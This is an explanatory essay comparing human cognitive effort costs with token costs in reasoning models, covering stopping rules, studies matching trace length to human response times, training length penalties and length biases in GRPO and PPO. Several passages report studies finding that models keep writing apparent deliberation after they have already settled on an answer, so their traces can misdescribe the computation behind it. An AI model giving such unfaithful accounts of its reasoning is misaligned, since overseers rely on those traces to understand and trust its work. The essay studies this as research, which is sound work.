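# How Human Cognitive Effort Costs Differ from Token Costs in Language Models

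## What is being compared, and why it matters

Cognitive effort is the deliberate use of more attention and control on a mental task than a person would use out of habit. People usually avoid it when they can. Most choose the less demanding of two tasks when the reward is the same, and many will accept a smaller reward to keep the easier task. The effort cost is whatever makes them accept the smaller reward.

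There is an apparent parallel in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They generally do better on hard problems when they write more, but writing takes computing power and time, so developers often penalise or limit length. A model, like a person, can therefore stop before doing the thinking that would have improved the result.

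Whether a model's token cost works like a person's effort cost affects what we can infer from the model's behaviour. Psychologists infer what people care about from the effort they spend. If the two costs work the same way, that inference might extend to models, and a model that reasons at length about one task and barely about another would give evidence of its goals. The same behaviour may only be evidence of an engineer's choice if the cost is just a number the engineer set. The answer also affects how we measure ability, since a model that stops early can fail a task it was able to do.

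### A tax calculation and an 800-token trace

People often avoid demanding mental work despite tangible benefits, according to *Wagers for work* (2024), an experimental study of which mental operations people find most costly. For example, a person may put off working out their income tax for another week even though they have the papers, know the arithmetic and are probably due a refund. The study gives a milder example, working out how to split a restaurant bill. Stronger avoidance appears in the N-back task, where participants watch a stream of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reports that participants forgo money, and will even choose physical pain, to escape the hardest versions.

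The tax calculation demands cognitive control, which Badre (2024) defines in *Cognitive Control* as the mechanisms that let people organise thought and behaviour in line with their goals. Signing the form is automatic, but working through an unfamiliar deduction means holding figures in mind, resisting the urge to guess and noticing mistakes. Effort is related to difficulty but distinct from it. Otto and colleagues observe that making out a blurred picture can be hard without being effortful.

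The same papers could also be given to a reasoning model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the text so far, so an intermediate result, once written, is available to every later step. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace. In this example, the model writes a modest trace of 800 tokens, roughly 600 words, and then gives a figure. By comparison, in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) ran two small reasoning models on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the models averaged about 2,800 and 3,000 tokens.

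Models learn to work this way largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure assigns each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. For reasoning models, the reward usually depends on the outcome (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*). This training favours whatever writing tends to precede right answers, which has led models to write long traces.

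A reward for correct answers alone does not penalize length, so a token cost, meaning any pressure against generating more tokens, must have another source. It may be a length penalty, which is a term in the training reward that falls as the output gets longer. It may also be a hard limit, a price per token, or an effort setting with which a user or developer tells the model how much to reason. The stop at 800 tokens therefore has several possible explanations, including that the calculation was finished. The postponed tax return also has several possible explanations, and psychologists disagree about them.

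### Three accounts of human effort

The intrinsic account holds that mental effort itself has negative value for the person doing it, much as discomfort does. On this view, a person may put off a tax return even on an afternoon with nothing else to do.

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes that thinking displaces something else worth doing, because the mental mechanisms behind controlled thought can serve only a few tasks at once. On this opportunity-cost account, the feeling of effort is how we experience the comparison between the present task and the next-best use of those mechanisms, so it should weaken when the alternatives are poor.

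On the motivational account, a person's effort depends on how much they value the outcome and how likely they think they are to reach it. *Cognitive control* (2025), a paper on mental health, describes people as weighing these benefits against the cost of the effort. For example, a person would finish a tax return sooner if they expected a bigger refund or felt more confident with the form.

Otto and colleagues find no consensus on where the cost of effort comes from. The intrinsic account has to explain why people do crosswords for pleasure. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) review extensive evidence that effort can add value as well as subtract it. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) grants that treating effort as a signal of cost usefully covers both mental and physical effort, but rejects cost-based accounts of the experience as a whole.

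The accounts also address somewhat different questions. Otto and colleagues point out that motivational theories take the effort cost as given and explain how much effort a person invests. The intrinsic and opportunity-cost accounts offer explanations of the cost itself. The motivational account is therefore compatible with either of the others, and a language model could respond to incentives as people do even if its cost had a quite different origin.

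### A common rule for when to stop

Seconds of human thought and tokens of model output have no common unit. What the two systems do share is a decision, whether to think further or stop, and research on metareasoning (reasoning about how much to reason) supplies a rule for it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with defining the value of computation in 1991 as the expected improvement in a decision from further computation, minus the cost of computing. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, applies a version that looks one step ahead to both people and reasoning models. In simple notation, a system should continue while

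E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > k

The state is all the information the system has at that moment. For the taxpayer it includes the figures worked out so far, and for the model it is the question plus the trace up to that point. V is the value, judged by the system's own objective, of stopping in a given state and giving the best answer available. E is the expectation, the average over the possible outcomes of the next step, weighted by their probabilities. k is the cost of taking that step and must be in the same units as V.

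To illustrate the rule, suppose a right answer scores 100 points, a wrong answer scores 0, and each step is 200 tokens long.

| Tokens written | Chance that an answer given now is right | Expected gain from the next 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25 points |
| 200 | 45% | 17 points |
| 400 | 62% | 12 points |
| 600 | 74% | 6 points |
| 800 | 80% | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1 point |

If each step subtracts 4 points (k = 4), the model should stop at 800 tokens, because the next step would add only 3. With k at 10 it should stop at 600, and with k at 2 it should continue to 1,000. If k is 4 but a right answer is worth 200 points instead of 100, every gain doubles. The step after 800 tokens then adds 6 points, so the model should again continue to 1,000. The stopping point depends just as much on expected progress. On a problem where each step adds only 3 percentage points, with k at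 4 and a right answer worth 100, the model should answer at once with a 20% chance of being right, which would look like giving up to an observer.

Halving the cost had exactly the same effect here as doubling the value of success, so an observer who sees only that the trace grew from 800 to 1,000 tokens cannot tell which change occurred. This makes it very hard to infer motives from token counts, which is why a useful experiment changes one quantity and holds the others constant.

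The human accounts fit the same rule. For the taxpayer, k might be the unpleasantness of another half hour of arithmetic (the intrinsic account) or the value of the film they are missing (the opportunity-cost account). The motivational account mostly concerns V, which grows with the refund, and how much progress the taxpayer expects to make.

Considering only the next step can make someone stop too early. The first half hour on a tax return goes on finding receipts and does nothing for the final figure, so a strict one-step rule would never let anyone begin. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a fuller condition, that thinking should continue when the best outcome reachable later makes up for all the computation still needed to get there. Suppose one step adds nothing and the next adds 40 points, with 4 points deducted for the computation in each. The first step alone loses 4 points, but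 the two together gain 32.

Deciding whether to stop also requires knowing how likely the current answer is to be right, not just having a good forecast of the final result. Zhou and colleagues describe two traces, each with a 50% chance of ending in a right answer if the model continues. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and 25% in the second, so stopping raises the chance of a right answer in the first and lowers it in the second. They also allow for a penalty on further reasoning, which can make stopping the better choice even when more reasoning would improve the answer. In the second trace, continuing gains 25 percentage points, or 25 points of value on the scale above. If that takes another 3,000 tokens at one point per hundred, the penalty is 30 points, which exceeds the gain, so the model should stop.

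De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation as a training reward. The reward for a trace is the increase it produces in the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer, minus a constant times the number of tokens. In each round, they generated several traces per question, kept those with above-average reward and trained the model on them. With Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the average trace was 146 tokens long, compared with 215 under an established method that selects traces only for reaching the right answer. The shorter traces brought no visible loss of accuracy, which was 63.5% compared with 61.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

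In that experiment, the researchers set k at 0.1 to bring costs and benefits to a similar scale, and applied it only during training. The finished model is not penalised for length when it answers a question, but it has learned a tendency to write less. That tendency can fit the rule well without the model calculating V or k, just as habit may lead a practised taxpayer to stop checking. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that the model has a cost in the human sense.

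### Goals, abilities and retargeting

V depends on what a system is trying to achieve, so a change of goals can change how long the system thinks. An accountant may spend the evening on a client's tax return and leave their own undone, even though they have the same skills for both. Competence here means what a system can achieve on a task when it thinks enough to use its abilities. Its performance on a given occasion may fall well below that.

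Retargeting means changing the goal of a system's problem-solving while leaving the problem-solving itself in place. The idea comes from a proposal for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) suggested finding the process inside a trained system that searches for solutions, finding the system's internal representation of the desired goal, and pointing the search at it. The plan needs a search process that can be redirected, and Wentworth and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments about whether the systems that matter will have one.

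Effort matters here because, if a system's goals decide which of its abilities it uses, changing the goals may change what it can do in practice. Suppose developers retarget a model and its score on a hard task drops. The model may have lost competence, for instance because shortcuts it learned for the old goal don't help with the new one. In the rule's terms, expected progress per step has fallen. Or the model may be as competent as before, but the task is worth so little under the new goal that it stops after 200 tokens. Requiring a longer trace could fix the second problem but would help much less with lost shortcuts. The source of the token cost also matters. A limit or price imposed from outside stays the same when the goal changes, whereas a tendency that training has built into the model might not.

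These dependencies suggest an order for judging the comparison. The first step is to establish how closely models resemble people, which determines how much there is to explain. Wang notes that models tend to write longer traces on problems that take people longer. The second step is to trace the token cost to its source, because a training penalty and a price per token act at different times and on different parties. The three human accounts then supply three tests: whether a model treats thinking as something to avoid in itself, whether the value of alternatives changes how long it thinks, and whether larger incentives do. After these tests, one can ask what a model's token use reveals about its goals, and whether retargeting could direct that use elsewhere without loss of competence.

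## Checking how far token counts match human thinking time

The main evidence that the same problems are demanding for people and models comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in *PNAS* in November 2025. They compared how long people spent on a set of problems with the number of tokens in models' reasoning traces for the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on how much work the problem takes.

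The study covered seven tasks. Two were arithmetic, one with sums written in digits and the other with sums written in words. The rest were syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are logically consistent, relational problems (if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cy, is Ann taller than Cy?), short stories that call for intuitive judgement, and puzzles from a test called ARC. An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

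In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that trace length for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average correlation with human response time of 0.57 within a task and 0.97 across tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Among problems of one kind, trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in human times (0.57 squared).

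The 0.97 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only seven points, one for each task, and the tasks differ enormously in length. Any system that writes a line for a sum and several pages for a grid puzzle would score well. The within-task figure is a harder test because it depends on whether token counts are higher for a difficult syllogism than for an easy one.

De Varda's team got the same result with five other models, and a similar result holds outside textbook problems. In *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, Davidson (2025) found that trace length predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions, consistently across three leading models. People took longer and models wrote more when Davidson held important variables constant.

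### What the match can show

A correlation like this shows that two systems put problems in a similar order, but not that either of them treats thinking as a cost. For example, multiplying two 2-digit numbers by the school method requires 4 single-digit products, and multiplying two 4-digit numbers requires 16. A child and a simple computer program both take longer over the second problem, so their times would correlate strongly over a hundred such problems. But the child might give something up to avoid the work, while the program has no preference.

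Under the stopping rule, problems that need more steps take longer whatever the cost of a step, k, because the expected gain from another step stays high for longer. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If a developer trained a model to halve every trace, its correlation with human times would stay the same, even though the pressure to write less had increased. So we can't use the match to tell how large a token cost is or where it comes from.

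In early 2026, Dujmović raised a related objection in *PNAS*, using an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that similar patterns of behaviour do not show that two systems share a mechanism. According to Hu and Wang's summary of their reply, De Varda and colleagues defended the match at the rational level, not the algorithmic one. A rational-level account describes the problem a system faces and what a sensible use of limited resources would look like, while an algorithmic account describes the steps the system actually takes.

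The reply accepts most of Dujmović's point, which is consistent with the researchers telling MIT News that they still want to know whether models represent information as brains do. The remaining claim is that the match is real and needs explaining. That claim is reasonable, but it gives only modest support for interpreting a model's token use as one would a person's effort, because the disagreement among psychologists is about what underlies the behaviour.

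### Whether the written tokens do any work

A second objection is that the model may not need the reasoning tokens to reach its answers. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested this by changing the length of the reasoning trace. They ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on six of the seven tasks at low, medium and high effort settings, and also with the trace removed. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. They also compared one-digit and two-digit sums, using 12 sums in total. People were slower on the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

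Vankov and colleagues suggest that models train on data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions. A model could then learn to give long answers to problems that look hard, without using the extra tokens for anything.

De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and follows the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang ran a version of their test on gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, using 168 arithmetic problems. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that need it, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. The models produced more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was a comparison of one-digit with two-digit numbers in the smaller model, the same contrast in which Vankov and colleagues had found little difference.

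The figure of 47 out of 48 somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 48 comparisons are 16 comparisons each run at three effort settings, which hardly changed the traces. A model might also write more about longer problems simply because it copies them out. The carrying comparison is the most informative because it largely avoids this problem. The sums 23 + 45 and 27 + 45 are equally long, but only the second needs a carry. When the sums were in digits, people were reliably slower on sums that needed a carry, and gpt-oss-120b wrote reliably more for them at all three settings. When the sums were in words, neither people nor the models showed a clear effect.

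Both sides can be right. A pupil told to show their working will write more for 27 + 45 than for 23 + 45, even if they know both answers by heart. The length of the working then reflects the structure of the sum and is weak evidence of what the pupil needed to do to get the answer. Vankov's no-trace condition suggests that models, like this pupil, often don't need the working on easy tasks. It is less informative about hard ones. Wang left arithmetic out of a later analysis because every reasoning model in the dataset was at ceiling on it, so extra tokens could not raise their scores.

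In the third letter, Y. Hu suggested that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without faithfully describing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can indicate something about how much work a problem takes even if the trace is not faithful. People who think aloud also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning, but psychologists still learn from how long they take.

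Several studies bear on how much of a reasoning trace contributes to the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* tracked which answer two large models, one of them a version of DeepSeek-R1, had internally settled on as they wrote their traces. The models often kept writing what looked like deliberation after they had in effect decided, especially on easier tasks. But "wait" and announcements of a discovery tended to appear in responses where the model was genuinely uncertain. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to examine whether trace length reflects problem difficulty, and they describe the correlation as brittle. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in models'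 traces on mathematics problems had little causal effect on the answer.

Padding of this sort matters more when researchers use token counts to measure the amount of effort than when they only compare which problems get longer traces. Suppose an easy problem needs 50 tokens and gets 150 tokens of padding, while a hard one needs 1,000 and gets 200. The totals are 200 and 1,200, so the hard problem still has the longer trace, but it appears to need 6 times as much work when it really needs 20 times as much. This distortion is a particular problem if the padding is heaviest on easy problems, as Goodfire's results suggest.

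Token counts can also understate the work a model does, because some of it is never written down. De Varda told MIT News that the actual computation probably takes place in an abstract form that isn't language. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so 1,000 tokens from one model may be more or less text than 1,000 from another, and a larger model does more computation for each token. Human response times include the time it takes to read the question and press the key, so they don't measure thinking alone.

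### Turning the effort setting up and down

If the match between people and models reflects something about how models reason, it might change when a model reasons more or less. Hu and Wang tested this with the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. They used six of the seven original tasks, leaving out ARC on the grounds that it depends on visual and spatial intuitions. They considered three possibilities: the match might improve with effort, peak at medium effort because models underthink at low and overthink at high, or stay the same.

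The correlation between token counts and human times barely changed with the effort setting. Across tasks, it was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and the model, but for any one task they hardly changed between settings. Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how to distribute its tokens over problems, and that the effort setting caps length without changing that distribution. For example, a cap of several thousand tokens would not affect a sum that takes 100.

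That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because the effort settings barely changed trace length. On both arithmetic tasks, the average trace at high effort was about 1.0 times as long as at low effort. The change was larger on the consistency and relational problems, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. If a model writes almost the same traces at three settings, their correlations with human times will also be almost the same, whatever explains the match. Hu and Wang wrote in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting didn't change trace length.

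The statistics are also inconclusive. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Theirs were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the hypothesis that the setting made no difference to the match predicted the results about 2.4 times as well as the hypothesis that it did. By convention, even moderate evidence requires a ratio of 3. The calculation used only 12 pairs of correlations (two models on six tasks), and both models come from the same family. Hu and Wang acknowledge these limits and put more weight on how close the average correlations were. But one would expect nearly identical traces to produce close averages.

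The same problem weakens part of Vankov and colleagues' case. They used one of the same models and the same low, medium and high settings, so accuracy may have stayed steady partly because the traces differed too little to matter. Their no-trace condition avoids the problem because it certainly changed the length. To be convincing, either experiment would need to change trace length substantially on every task, for example by doubling or halving it, and use problems hard enough for the difference to show.

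### Successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle

Models and people may spend longer on the same problems but behave differently once they are stuck. To examine this, Wang reanalysed the data that De Varda and colleagues released, along with the human datasets behind it. Wang distinguishes registering difficulty, which shows up as longer work on harder problems, from allocating deliberation, which is about when to continue and when to stop. For example, two people may agree on which crossword clues are hard, even if one gives up on them after a minute and the other keeps trying for hours.

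Wang compared correct attempts with incorrect ones. Simply comparing their averages would be misleading, because hard problems take longer and produce more wrong answers. Here is an invented example with two puzzles and 20 attempts.

| Puzzle | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, averaging 32 seconds | 1, taking 25 seconds |
| Hard | 3, averaging 140 seconds | 7, averaging 110 seconds |
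| Both together | 12, averaging 59 seconds | 8, averaging 99 seconds |

On each puzzle, the successful attempts took longer. With the puzzles combined, the failures seem to take much longer, but only because most of them were on the hard puzzle. Item fixed effects remove this distortion. They give every puzzle its own baseline, so the analysis asks only whether an attempt was long or short for that puzzle. Slightly simplified, Wang's equation is

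log(length) = item baseline + system baseline + β × correct + γ × correct × model

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. β is therefore the difference between successful and failed attempts for people, and γ is how much that difference changes for models. Because the equation uses logarithms, it compares ratios within each system, so there is no need to convert seconds into tokens.

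The main test used ARC puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts and 1,637 model traces. All the reasoning models were open-weight, so the comparison leaves out the leading closed systems. Trace length loosely followed the human ordering of the puzzles, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But length was related to success in opposite directions for people and models. For people, β was +0.24, so a successful attempt lasted about 27% longer than a failed attempt at the same puzzle. The coefficient for the difference between models and people, γ, was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large in models as in people. When Wang analysed the models alone, successful traces were about a fifth shorter than failed ones.

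In the records of participants' actions, the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people evidently gave up early, and others worked hard and still failed. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halved β, to about +0.13, so part of the extra time on successful attempts was associated with more editing. The models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones, and they also contained more hedging phrases, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", than successful traces of the same length.

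Wang explains the gap with the value of computation. A person who stops early may have decided that more work is unlikely to help. A model that continues may still estimate that another step is likely to help, or its training may have favoured features of long responses whether or not they lead to right answers. A model could also continue because the cost per step is low, which makes even a tiny expected gain worth pursuing. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but they show that models can agree with people about which puzzles are hard and still not disengage as people do. This counts against any simple claim that the two costs work alike.

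On the short stories, the slopes had the same signs as on ARC, with a γ of −0.41, though the human slope alone was not statistically significant. On the relational task, by contrast, successful attempts were longer for both people (by 0.42 log units) and models (by 0.31) when Wang analysed the two groups separately. When Wang analysed them together on the 58 problems they shared, successful attempts were still longer for people (+0.47) but were shorter for models (−0.50).

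The reversal comes from the baselines. In the joint analysis, each problem has one baseline, which mostly reflects the human data because there are many more human attempts. If a problem is easy for people but unusually hard for models, the models will write long traces on it and often fail, and those failures will look excessively long against the baseline. In the separate analysis, the models' own baseline accounts for how hard the problem is for them. Each model also made only 5 to 8 errors on this task, so a few odd problems could strongly affect the result. The relational results still show a gap between people and models, but they don't show that models generally write longer when they fail.

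All of these results are also limited because the dataset contains only one scored answer from each model on each problem. Comparing successful and failed traces for one puzzle therefore means comparing different models, for instance a short success from DeepSeek-R1 with a long failure from another company's model. This can't show whether a given model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same puzzle on another try. The human data have a similar gap, because they don't identify participants. More motivated people may both spend longer and succeed more often, which would produce a positive β even if nobody decided that a puzzle was hopeless.

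Models also don't necessarily write more on failed problems because they were trained to reason. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, also wrote longer outputs when it made errors on the relational task. On ARC, about 85% of the scored model traces ended in a wrong answer.

Wang proposes an experiment that would address several of these problems. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, assign each run a random token budget, and measure the model's accuracy at each budget. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, then longer reasoning helps on average, even though some long runs still fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens are wasted.

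### Everyday explanations and invented words

Two later studies made the comparison on tasks outside the original seven. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the question doesn't reveal the answer or how hard it is to find. The task therefore helps answer Vankov and colleagues' suggestion that models have learned which problems look hard.

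Arthur tested 120 people on 160 such items. Reading time was a serious complication because item length correlated at 0.67 with how long people took. After removing the effect of length, Arthur still found a positive correlation between token counts and human times for all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. But DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, also showed a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step, and DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not reliably higher. Reasoning training may therefore account for less of the match than the original study suggests.

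Arthur also showed how noisy a single trace can be. Averaging 25 runs per item, with some randomness in how the model picks each token, raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The gain for DeepSeek-R1 was smaller and within the margin of error. Studies that use one trace per problem, including Wang's reanalysis and Hu and Wang's experiment, may underestimate how well a model's typical trace length follows difficulty for humans.

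With invented words, however, the number of reasoning tokens that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini produced had no consistent relation to how difficult people found the task (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026, *Pseudowords as probes*). The human data came from Italian speakers who chose which of two options was closer in meaning to a target, where either the target or both options were made up. For example, given *alcolismo* (alcoholism), participants chose between *enfi* and *mavinchi*.

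Part of the reason may be, as Chen and colleagues suggest, that models break invented words into fragments that don't match the sounds and endings people respond to. The task also offers little to deliberate about. People were often almost evenly split, and they were asked to go by intuition. The difficulty of a sum or a grid puzzle depends largely on how many steps it takes to reach the answer, and both people and models have to get through those steps somehow. Choosing between *enfi* and *mavinchi* has no such steps, so a person can hesitate for reasons that wouldn't make a model's trace longer.

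## Tracing where a model's token cost comes from

Even if trace length matched human thinking time perfectly, the match would not explain why a model stops when it does. Developers' reports on how they train and run their models partly explain this. Different parties influence trace length at different times, and a running model can detect only some of these influences.

| Source of pressure | Who imposes it | When it acts | Can the running model detect it? |
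|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | The developer | During training | No |
| Side effect of the training algorithm | Nobody deliberately | During training | No |
| Length stated in the prompt | The developer trains obedience, and the prompt's writer picks the length | Penalty in training, request at run time | It can read the request |
| Hard limit | Developer, evaluator or user | When the output reaches the limit | Only if the prompt states it |
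| Effort setting | User or developer | At run time, after training has given the setting its meaning | Yes, if the setting appears in the prompt |
| Price per token | The company selling access | When the user pays the bill | Only if the prompt states it |

### Penalties in the training reward

The reasoning model Kimi k1.5 wrote longer and longer responses during reinforcement learning. The extra length improved its results, but the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, considered very long reasoning expensive to train and run, and noted that people often dislike it. They added a length reward that compares each attempt at a question with the other attempts at the same question. For a correct answer it is

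length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A wrong answer gets this amount or zero, whichever is lower, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus but a long one still loses points. Suppose three attempts are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens long. They get +0.5, 0 and −0.5 if all are correct, and 0, 0 and −0.5 if all are wrong.

The penalty per token under this formula depends on how much the attempts differ in length. In the example, the penalty for an extra 1,000 tokens is half a point. If the attempts ranged from 1,000 to 21,000 tokens, it would be a twentieth of a point. So the model has no single per-token penalty to learn, even though the developers wrote the formula down. The Kimi Team also found that the penalty could slow early training, so they switched it on later.

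Other developers treat failures in the opposite way. Autothink, a method covered in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), rewards correct responses for being short and incorrect ones for being long, so that the model explores a problem thoroughly when it is failing. A model trained this way might persist with a hopeless puzzle simply because training rewarded persistence.

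*ExpThink* (2026) shows how the size of a length penalty affected a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method reduces the reward for correct answers that are too long. When those answers earned nothing, just like wrong ones, the model learned to write very short responses and became less accurate. When long correct answers kept 70% of their reward, accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher on most benchmarks than under the researchers' preferred setting, but responses were over 50% longer.

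*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training penalty on words that signal reflection, rather than on length. The penalty did not apply to thinking-mode responses to maths and reasoning tasks, where such words are a legitimate part of the output. Near the end of training, the average maths response contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less steeply, from 0.75 to 0.21, which suggests that the responses also became much shorter.

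### The best length under a fixed price

A simpler penalty charges the same price for every token. Suppose a correct answer earns V, each token costs λ, and the chance of being right after L tokens is

p(L) = 0.9 − 0.6 × exp(−L/1000)

With no thinking the model has a 30% chance of being right, and more thinking can bring that close to 90%. The expected reward is V × p(L) − λL. This is the stopping rule with a step of one token and λ as the cost k, so the best place to stop is where the next token adds exactly as much as it costs. The slope of p is 0.0006 × exp(−L/1000), which gives

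V × 0.0006 × exp(−L/1000) = λ

L = 1000 × ln(0.0006 × V/λ)

| V | λ | Best length | Chance of being right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1,790 tokens | 80% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1,100 tokens | 70% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 1,790 tokens | 80% | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0 tokens | 30% | 0.30 |

Doubling the per-token penalty, λ, shortens the best trace by about 690 tokens and lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Doubling the value of a correct answer, V, as well restores the original length, because the formula depends only on the ratio λ/V. A model that has learned the best length therefore behaves identically in the first and third rows. When the ratio is 0.0006 or more, the penalty for even the first token is at least as large as its benefit, so the model should answer at once.

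### Length pressure that nobody intended

Training can also change the length of a model's responses when the reward depends only on correctness. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the early reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, generates several attempts at each question and calculates an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes tokens more likely if they are in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative.

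Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If two wrong attempts each have an advantage of −1, each token in a 500-token attempt gets a push of −0.002, while each token in a 5,000-token attempt gets only −0.0002. Training therefore discourages long failures less, and the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, which creates an unintended token cost.

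Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from the algorithm, then compared the original and revised versions on a small model learning mathematics. With the original algorithm, responses kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. The revised algorithm limited this growth, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks became much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar pattern with another training method. Learning from both right and wrong answers produced longer responses than learning from right answers alone.

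Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that failures make responses longer but dispute the explanation. They point out that a longer response also has more tokens to add up before the division. In their account, a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends the response, so later responses get longer. This argument seems incomplete, because the same update also lowers the probability of the response's other tokens.

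Their analysis of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is more persuasive. With the usual settings, the average loss from a failed attempt is roughly inversely proportional to its length, so a failure ten times as long counts about a tenth as much. To test this, they trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed. Every attempt received the same reward of −0.5, so longer reasoning earned no extra reward, yet the loss fell as the responses grew. The experiment is tiny, but it largely rules out that the responses grew because more thinking helped.

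Fatemi and colleagues also found that a second round of training, on problems the model could solve at least occasionally, made responses much shorter while keeping or improving accuracy. The reward contained no length penalty.

These results may explain why Wang found that models' failed traces on ARC puzzles were longer than their successful ones. Training of this kind could make a model write more when it is failing, even if it had no estimate of whether more thinking would help. Later algorithms weight tokens differently to reduce this bias, but according to *λ-GRPO* (2025) they only partly succeed.

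Training examples can also affect how many tokens a model uses. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a task that combined summing and squaring. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which people usually assemble without any rule for how long to think. They trained a small model on examples in which the trace for a combined task was about as long as the traces for its two parts added together. The model's departures from that pattern fell by 40.5%, although the method never penalized it for using tokens. Hu and Wang cite a related result in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces still write long traces but match human times much less closely, with the average correlation falling from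 0.64 to 0.34.

### Stated lengths and hard limits

Developers can also train a model to match a length given in the prompt. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each maths question, choosing the target at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the response missed the target.

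With a target of 2,000 tokens, a right answer earns 0.85 whether it is 1,500 or 2,500 tokens long. Below the target, an extra token therefore raises the reward even if the model has already found the answer. A trace from this model may be long only because the prompt set a high target.

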